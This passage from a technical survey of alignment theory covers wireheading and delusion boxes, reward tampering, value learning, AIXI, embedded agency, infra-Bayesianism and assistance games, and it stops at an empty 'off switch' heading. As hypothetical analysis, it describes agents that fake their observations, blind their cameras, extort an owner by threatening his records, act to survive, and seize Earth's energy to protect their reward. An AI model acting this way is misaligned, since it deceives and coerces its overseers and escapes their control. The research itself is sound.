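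Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied tampering with a device they call the *delusion box*. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P a step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box pays the maximum reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

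P > 1 / (2 − r̄),

which is 2/3 when honest work earns 0.5. That is far above the 1/9 in the ten-step example because Ring and Orseau make every assumption in favour of honesty. Their threshold guarantees that the agent cheats, but it may cheat much sooner.

Ring and Orseau also consider three other agents. One tries to reach a goal that it recognizes from its observations, so it fakes those observations. Another tries to predict its observations correctly, so it makes the box output something trivially predictable. The last tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, and it avoids the box because faked observations would teach it nothing. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But an agent that pursues its objective without faking its observations is only useful to people who share that objective, and Ring and Orseau give no reason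 to think that people want an agent to learn as much as it can whatever the consequences. They present most of this as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems.

The box gives the reward seeker the maximum reward forever, so when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, only a change to that code can reduce its total reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, an optimal reward seeker therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

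### Misalignment as a number

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, turned these worries into a definition. They assume that the designer has a true utility function over histories of the world. The agent has its own utility function ũ over what it does and observes. To compare them, let û be the expected true utility given the agent's actions and observations. If the agent starts with policy π in the true environment μ, then

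misalignment = the expected value, in μ, of |û − ũ|.

(Everitt and Hutter first rescale the two functions so that they are comparable.) They call the expected true utility the agent's *true value*, and the expected value of ũ its *intelligence* in μ. Then

true value ≥ intelligence − misalignment,

because the difference between two averages cannot exceed the average size of the difference.

In the ten-step example, suppose the owner values each step of honest work at 0.5 and tampering at 0. Without rescaling, an agent that works honestly has a true value of 5, an intelligence of 5 and a misalignment of 0. An agent that seizes the channel has a true value of 0, an intelligence of 9 and a misalignment of 9. Both have the same reward function, so misalignment in this sense depends on what the agent ends up doing, and a designer cannot determine it from the reward function in advance. Calculating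 it also requires the true utility function and the true environment, which designers lack.

The definition is more useful for comparing designs. One can specify how an agent chooses its actions, list everything those actions might affect, and ask whether its best policy includes tampering. For an agent that maximizes its reward signal, Everitt and Hutter prove that any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, whatever corruption produced it, since no sum of rewards could be higher. Designers therefore can't reliably prevent tampering by punishing it through the reward, because an agent that can tamper well enough can also remove the punishment.

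Putting a human in charge of the reward doesn't help. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and its signal is encrypted, so the robot seizes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward.

Changing how the agent plans does help. In *simulation optimization*, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function instead of predicting its future reward signal. In the ten-step example, the current function gives 5 to a future of honest work and 0 to one in which the agent only seizes the channel, so the agent works. Everitt and Hutter prove that a future with maximum reward is optimal for such an agent only if it is also optimal under the current reward function.

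The current reward function can still be wrong, and misleading inputs can still make it assign high reward. A surveillance robot rewarded for seeing less crime could black out its cameras, and its current reward function would rate this highly because it depends only on what the cameras show. Everitt and Hutter later replaced this report with a fuller treatment of reward tampering, which distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

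### Utility functions in place of rewards

Giving an agent a utility function over the state of the world is one way to stop it being satisfied with faked observations. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, favours utility functions that the agent applies to its own model of the environment. If the agent's goal is to reduce crime, for example, blacking out the cameras doesn't help, because it doesn't reduce crime in the model. The model has to be accurate, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

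Replacing AIXI's reward with a general utility function is difficult because some of the programs in AIXI's sum eventually stop producing output, so their probability doesn't go to any complete future. Researchers have often treated this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. They then calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, a kind of average for incomplete probabilities, which here gives the missing part the worst value it could have.

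The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. Suppose one step remains and utilities run from −1 to 0. Action A gives −0.2 for certain. Action B gives −0.3 with probability 0.5, and the other half of the probability is missing. If missing probability means death and death has utility 0, B is worth −0.15 and the agent prefers it. If it means ignorance, which is assigned the worst utility of −1, B is worth −0.65 and the agent prefers A. When utilities run from 0 to 1, the two interpretations agree because death and the worst future both have utility 0.

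The extension lets AIXI pursue almost any goal, but somebody still has to supply the goal. Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent should learn it. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, credit him with the first formal treatment of the agent alignment problem. In Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and chooses the action that maximizes

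Σ(h) P(h) · Σ(U) P(U | h) · U(h),

where h runs over the complete histories that could follow the action. P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function if h is what happens. The agent scores each possible future by the values it would have reason to hold in that future.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a sandwich to a customer at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the customer wants it at work, and a sandwich in the right place is worth 1. The drone can guess, ask (which reduces the value by 0.1), or write a fake answer into its own records. If P(U | h) follows the rules of probability, a fake answer is no evidence of what the customer wants, so faking is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9. But if the drone's rule is to trust whatever is in its records, faking an answer is worth 1, so the drone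 will do it.

Everitt and Hutter prove both claims in a more general setting. An agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the data if it and its value-learning rule form a single Bayesian reasoner. If the rule instead works like a lookup table and takes the latest entry as correct, the agent can prefer to corrupt the data. The Bayesian result moves the problem to the prior, because someone must still decide which utility functions to include, how likely each one is at the start, and how human behaviour bears on them. Dewey's equation takes these choices as given.

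### Learning from a corrupted reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, proposed an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about the right utility function instead of as something to maximize. How much the agent can learn from it depends on how the signal might be corrupted.

An agent can learn nothing without assumptions about how its reward is corrupted. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove this as a "no free lunch" theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They measure a policy by its *regret*, the difference between the true reward it earns and the most it could have earned. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

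In their example, a robot observes a high reward when it stands in the shower. Showering may be valuable, or the water may have short-circuited the robot's sensor and it should be baking cakes. Suppose the robot acts for ten steps. In one world, each step in the shower is truly worth 1 and each step of baking 0, and in the other world the values are reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it earns G in the first world, it earns 10 − G in the second, so its regrets are 10 − G and G. One of them must be at least 5, and the robot can't use its observations to do better.

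Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, since observed reward has no connection to true reward when the corruption is unrestricted. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the two are related. They also show that mild restrictions are not always enough, because a Bayesian agent that tries to correct for corruption can have nearly the maximum regret even under strong simplifying assumptions.

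### The argument for catastrophe

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this ambiguity could be fatal. Suppose that a box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent's experience so far fits both the hypothesis that its reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it receives a reward of 1, it has learned that the reward depends on what the camera sees, and that it can keep getting reward by showing the camera the paper.

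As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Decoder, an agent trying to make the camera see a 1 can always use more energy to reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans damage the camera. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
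- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- Testing the two hypotheses is cheap whichever is true.
- If no theoretical argument rules out a way for the agent to gain great power, there probably is one.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents at a game it is possible to win.

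The assumptions contain words such as "strong", "cheap" and "probably", so the argument is not a theorem and a single counterexample would not refute it. People can only debate how plausible each assumption is. Cohen assigns probabilities to them in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and concludes that the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 35%.

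Critics mostly doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether reward is really the optimization target. AIXI maximizes reward by definition, whereas a neural network trained with rewards has only changed in ways that earned reward during training, and it might end up caring about something else. One critic gives the example of a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. The example is persuasive against the claim that every intelligent agent must wirehead, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce agents that refuse to.

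Cohen and colleagues also consider agents that avoid the assumptions, and explain their concerns about each. The simplest is a myopic agent. With a horizon of one step, the agent in the ten-step example would never seize the channel, because doing so immediately reduces its reward by 0.5. It would also never do useful work that takes more than one step to produce a reward.

Another common remedy is to train a model to imitate people, then train it further with rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies AIXI's mathematics to this method. In a new situation, a cautious Bayesian imitator gives some probability to behaviour that the person would never choose, especially if that behaviour is simple. Policies that get nearly the maximum reward can be simple. If the imitator gives such a policy a probability of 2^(−20),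 adopting it incurs a total penalty of only 20 bits, however long the policy runs. The penalty may therefore fail to stop the agent from maximizing its reward.

AIXI is uncomputable, so it is uncertain how far any of this applies to real systems. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. AIXI also cannot consider itself as part of its environment, because none of the programs it sums over is AIXI. Researchers have built rough approximations, and by 2011 one had learned to play Pacman, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large model trained to predict text may approximate AIXI's predictor, but they leave open how closely today's agents match its planning.

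### Which universal machine?

Whether AIXI would seize its reward channel has no definite answer until someone chooses the universal machine U. The choice hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's behaviour.

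Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. It uses any computable policy, called the dogma, and an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the dogma but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They construct a machine on which the hypothesis that the agent is in this environment has 1/ε times the combined weight of all the ordinary hypotheses. While the agent obeys, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so no evidence ever counts against it. With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from the dogma has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to yield more than ε.

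In the ten-step example, honest work earns 0.5 a step. If ε is 0.1 and the dogma is honest work, AIXI expects at most 0.09 from seizing the channel, so on this machine it works honestly. A different dogma could make it seize the channel at once or do nothing. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite horizon, every policy is the only optimal one for AIXI on some universal machine.

They regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. The dogmatic machine above can meet this requirement if its dogma is simple, because it needs only four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs and the translator in the other direction is then short. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard.

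The same paper undermines the claim that AIXI is optimal. In 2012 Hutter had supported that claim by citing *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival, some environment gives the policy more reward. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine.

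The underlying problem is that AIXI explores too little to correct a bad prior. A variant called BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. To achieve this, it must take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, a situation it cannot leave and in which its actions don't affect its reward, because every policy is then optimal.

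## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

AIXI cannot model itself as part of its environment, but any real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. An *embedded agent* is inside the game. It is smaller than its world, so it can't store a complete model of that world. Other things in the world can damage, copy or rewrite it. Its actions are events in that world, so it may be able to predict them before it chooses.

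Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had already tried to turn some of these difficulties into problem statements. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two. *Naturalized induction* is the problem of specifying which possible worlds contain a given agent, how to weight those worlds by simplicity, and how to score the agent. *Ontology identification* is the problem of how to find the things a goal refers to, such as diamonds, in a world model that may not be written in terms of atoms. Both problems call for definitions, so neither is a conjecture that a proof could settle.

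### The five-and-ten problem

An agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant show how it can end up taking the $5 even though it reasons correctly about its own code.

Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it receives. The world is a trivial program that sets U equal to A. The agent knows this program and its own. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

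if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the real payoffs are x = 5 and y = 10. But let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time the agent finds it, and takes the $5 because 5 is more than 0.
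2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, and the agent did not take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this much, because it knows both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, any suitable formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
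6. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent makes no logical mistake. Once it takes the $5, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10 then U = 10". Neither sentence describes what the agent *would* have received. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a long search lets the agent find the misleading proof.

An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds will take the $10, because the real payoffs are easy to prove. But if someone rewrites the world program so that the same payoffs are harder to prove, the misleading proof can become the shorter one.

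Reasoning with probabilities has a similar problem. To calculate the expected utility of taking the $10, the agent divides by the probability that it takes the $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the result is 0/0. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent always turns left, and knows that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because its circuits would be damaged, so it keeps turning left even if the road on the right is better.

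A designer could force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This often works, but Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where it fails. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing. Random trials would therefore mislead the agent about what would happen if it had such a policy.

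Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that wants to replace itself with a better version. The agent would like to prove in advance that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent must prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every P, including false ones.

### Predicting a world that contains the agent

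Guarantees for Bayesian learners usually assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. An embedded agent is too small to hold such a hypothesis about the world that contains it. Two agents, Alice and Bob, face a further difficulty if they try to model each other, because Alice's exact model of Bob must include Bob's model of Alice, which includes Alice's model of Bob, and so on.

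Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct repair to AIXI, called *joint AIXI*, which predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns whatever bit the agent outputs. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule, although a person would see it at once. They also prove that a standard adjustment, which makes the predictor's probabilities add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment whatever the actions are. The failure requires a specially chosen sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself.

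Another repair uses *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. An agent with such a device can include itself among its hypotheses. This makes realizability possible, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) considers the drawback too serious, because there are many such oracles and all the agents must use the same one, as if somebody had designed them to be compatible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) also works on universal predictors for embedded agents, and presents its approach as a framework for several agents learning together.

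### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the most developed attempt to rebuild the theory of agents without these assumptions. It aims for a general mathematical theory in which researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned. Its best-known part is *infra-Bayesianism*, which drops the requirement that a hypothesis describe the world completely.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified because it uses a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. Suppose a delivery robot can use a back corridor, where it succeeds with probability 0.6, or a crowded lobby. It can't predict how the people in the lobby will behave, and knows only that its chance of success there is between 0.5 and 0.9. A Bayesian robot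 that spread its belief evenly over that range would value the lobby at 0.7 and go that way. An infra-Bayesian robot values the lobby at 0.5, so it takes the corridor.

The robot must also learn which hypothesis is true. In a *robust bandit* problem, an adversary secretly picks a true hypothesis h. In each round the learner chooses an action x, the adversary chooses any distribution from the set h(x), and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it and receives a reward. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is

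R = T · V − (expected total reward), where V = max(x) min(P in h(x)) E_P[reward].

V is the best reward per round that someone who knew h could guarantee. It is 0.6 for the delivery robot.

Judging by the worst case need not be hopelessly pessimistic, because several hypotheses can be true at once, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Suppose the people in the lobby always leave the robot at least a 0.7 chance. If "between 0.7 and 0.9" is also among the robot's hypotheses, a learner with low regret must eventually average about 0.7 or better. It is cautious only about what none of its hypotheses can describe.

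Another well-known difficulty with worst-case reasoning is that an agent can abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a market robot must sell ice cream or may choose between soup and bread. The weather will be hot or cold, and the robot has no probabilities for it. Ice cream earns 10 in hot weather and nothing in cold, soup does the opposite, and bread earns 4 in either. The robot can plan to sell soup if it gets the choice, or plan to sell bread. Before the coin toss, the two plans compare as follows.

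| If the robot gets to choose, it sells | Average if hot | Average if cold | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bread | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Soup is the better plan. But once the coin gives the robot its choice, soup could earn 0 and bread is sure to earn 4, so a simple worst-case agent switches to bread. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian update avoids this. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent keeps the value of that branch as an offset. Here the agent remembers that the ice cream branch was already worth 5 in hot weather, so cold weather is the danger, and it stays with soup. Researchers have proved that this update is consistent over time, and it reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when each hypothesis is a single distribution.

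The same framework can represent worlds that respond to an agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box behind. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the opaque box average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for agents that take both. An ordinary learner that treats the contents as fixed would take both.

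Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the opaque box. It also had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in a test where the probabilities were partly unknown. These were small problems in which one decision didn't change the situation for the next, so the results are little evidence of how the agent would perform in a complicated world.

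### Regret bounds in 2025 and 2026

The agenda's clearest theorems are its regret bounds. Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gave a learner whose regret over T rounds grows as √T for a large class of robust bandits. Ignoring constants, that is a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Appel and Kosoy then found general upper and lower bounds that don't match but are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses permit regret that grows no faster than some power of T below 1. They also improved the best known growth rate from T^(2/3) to √T for a robust form of reinforcement learning with finitely many states. They did not show that their algorithms can run in a reasonable time.

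*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives two versions of a polynomial-time learner for one special case of robust bandits. Actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it knows about the equations. It repeats the action that looks best according to the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls too far outside. The version that repeats each action a fixed number of times has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. The other version stops repeating an action as soon as the outcomes contradict the ellipsoid, which reduces regret to about √T. No learner can improve on this except by logarithmic factors.

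Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best action is easy but learning is hard. Their theorem therefore falls far short of providing an efficient learner for the physical world.

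### Locating computations in the physical world

AIXI applies Occam's razor to the agent's observations, favouring short programs that predict what the agent will see. A theory written from an agent's point of view gives that agent a special place in the universe. Kosoy notes that scientists instead look for simple equations about particles and fields, and that equations for the colours on one person's retina would be extremely complicated.

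In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to remove this privilege. Their hypotheses describe physical states and the results of computations together, and their *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations a universe runs. If a screen displays whatever a program outputs, that dependence is a sign that the universe runs the program, but a screen that would show 7 regardless gives no such sign. The test works only if the hypothesis leaves the program's result open. With ordinary probability distributions the transform breaks down, and more or less every program counts as running. An agent is also a computation, so a physicalist agent can use the transform to look for itself in the universe instead of assuming where it is.

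The bridge transform is a precise definition, and Kosoy and Appel prove theorems about it. They have not proved that it picks out the computations people would say a universe runs, and it is hard to see what such a proof would look like. The definition also has an awkward consequence, the *monotonicity principle*, under which a physicalist agent cannot regard running a computation as bad. Many people would object to simulating someone in agony, but such an agent could not. Kosoy called the principle by far the biggest problem with the framework and has since outlined a possible solution.

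### Identifying the user

Kosoy's proposal for an aligned agent was originally called PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) and is now *Physicalist Superimitation*. The AI should work out what its user is trying to achieve and pursue it more effectively than the user could. Its objective has these steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Find the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
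3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user in each.

The first step needs a test for agency. Any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of a goal, even a rock's, if the goal is to do exactly what that rock does. Kosoy's tentative measure therefore penalizes contrived goals. It takes the length of the shortest program that achieves a goal at least as well as the program being tested, then subtracts the length of a description of that goal and the accompanying beliefs. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe winning at chess and 100,000 bits to write any program that wins as often as the one being tested. The tested program then scores about 99,000. It scores about 0 for the goal "do exactly what this program does", because that goal takes as long to describe as the program.

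For the second step, Kosoy imagines the AI starting up in a room with the user, who reads its output on a terminal while the AI watches through a camera. The two affect each other quickly and directly, and no other agent has such a close causal connection to the AI's early history. The AI infers goals only from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

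The third step has already produced a conjecture definite enough to be refuted, which is rare among proposals about alignment. Kosoy proposed that if one policy is AIXI's ideal policy for two computable utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a precise local sense. If true, this would have shown that ideal behaviour nearly determines the goal. She later added that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might hold.

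Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. An AI that starts from those beliefs can still reach better conclusions than the user if it sees more evidence. The danger is that the AI starts from different beliefs. For example, an influential AI might suspect that somebody is simulating it to manipulate it, while its less important user has no reason to suspect the same about themselves. Kosoy argues that, for physicalist agents, the AI's and the user's beliefs should agree, because anyone who simulates the AI's surroundings must also simulate the user in the room.

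Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence will reach similar conclusions. The conjecture is not yet a formal statement, because the framework has no general definition of what an agent believes after seeing evidence. She describes the whole proposal as informal and says she hopes to prove that it guarantees alignment.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, also aims to write down a complete goal in mathematics, but it relies on asking the user what they want instead of inferring it from behaviour. A person receives a file containing a question, works on it for a fixed period, such as a day, and saves an answer in another file. The definition covers computable worlds, weighted by simplicity, and locates the two files in them. It then replaces the question with another and takes the answer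 the person would have written. That answer can become the next question, so many short intervals can add up to a very long deliberation, whose result determines what the AI should do.

Leake has written much of this in mathematical notation, so QACI is closer to a finished definition than Physicalist Superimitation. But no one has proved that the search finds the real files rather than another pattern that fits the description, or that the long deliberation ends with something the person would endorse.

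### Objections and replies

A common objection to Kosoy's approach is that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions. She replies that words like "aligned" already assume people have values of some kind. The sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly defined either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without trouble. This is a fair defence of approximation, but it does not show that different reasonable ways of extracting a utility function from a person would agree closely enough for a powerful AI to act on the result.

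Others object that a proof of alignment would rest on unproven assumptions. Kosoy accepts this and compares her aim to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. A proof would reduce the problem to checking a list of stated assumptions, which she considers much better than a chain of arguments that may rest on unstated ones.

The theory is also far from the neural networks that companies train. Demski and Garrabrant reply that people build idealized models to understand something, not to run them. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described an ideal but impractical solution to chess that explained what practical programs were approximating. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory. Large language models are now an obvious example. Kosoy thinks that trained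 networks may already have the preference for simple, useful hypotheses that her theory needs. She gives research on this question low priority, partly because academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

It is also unclear how much an agent loses by being smaller than its world. Before his work with Kosoy on bandits, Pathak accepted that a learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but wondered when learning requires an exact simulation. The delivery robot, for instance, can learn when the lobby is crowded without simulating the people in it.

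One reviewer of Kosoy's agenda considers this kind of theory overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research, while another asks what the automated researchers are supposed to work on. The bandit paper gives some support to the second reviewer. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, and GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to √T. They had already defined regret and running time, so it was clear what would count as an improvement. Before they could give the model Physicalist Superimitation as a problem, they would have to decide what the theorem should be.

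## Assistance games: a machine that does not know the human's goal

Physicalist Superimitation would have an AI work out what its user wants and then pursue it. The *assistance game*, a much simpler model of the same idea, has been fully defined since 2016. In it, a human and a machine share one payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The machine has no goal apart from hers, so it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction.

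### The definition

The game grew out of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes that they act well, and infers their reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two faults in using this for alignment. A robot that watches a person fetch coffee every morning and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there, but someone who wanted a robot to make coffee would show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

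Their alternative is a *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R lead from state s to state s′;
- a set Θ of possible values for a hidden parameter θ, which represents the human's goal;
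- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and goal;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. At each step, they see the current state, act, and then see each other's action. The robot may base its choices on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, because those could reveal θ.

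A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. Finding the best pair is a formally stated problem, just like finding the delivery robot's best policy. When two cooperating players each have private information, finding their best policies can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to an ordinary POMDP with a single decision maker, which makes it easier to solve.

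The proof introduces a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator picks the robot's action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible goal. The human looks up her own goal and takes the action listed for it. The two players can do as well this way as with any other policies, because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| · |Θ| states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities.

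With four human actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator still has 4¹⁰, or about a million, rules to choose from at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational.

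Two papers from July 2026 try to reduce the computation further. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the remaining planning is still too slow for a robot to do as it works. The paper gives a faster method that is exact when the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* considers repeated play in which the human and the assistant both learn. It gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

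### Why the human gains by teaching

The definition doesn't require the human to teach the robot her goal, but she often does better by teaching it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

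Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples.

| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Making two staples is worth slightly more to her, but it leads the robot to think she cares much more about staples than she does. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69.0 to 69.3, because most people in this example have stronger preferences than that.

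Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot watched one demonstration to learn which places on a grid were good. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited other good places. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. A designer who assumes that users will simply do the task well should therefore expect experienced users to teach the robot instead.

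To play the best pair of policies, the two players must also agree on it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is "clearly infeasible in reality", since nobody can program the human. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

### The off switch

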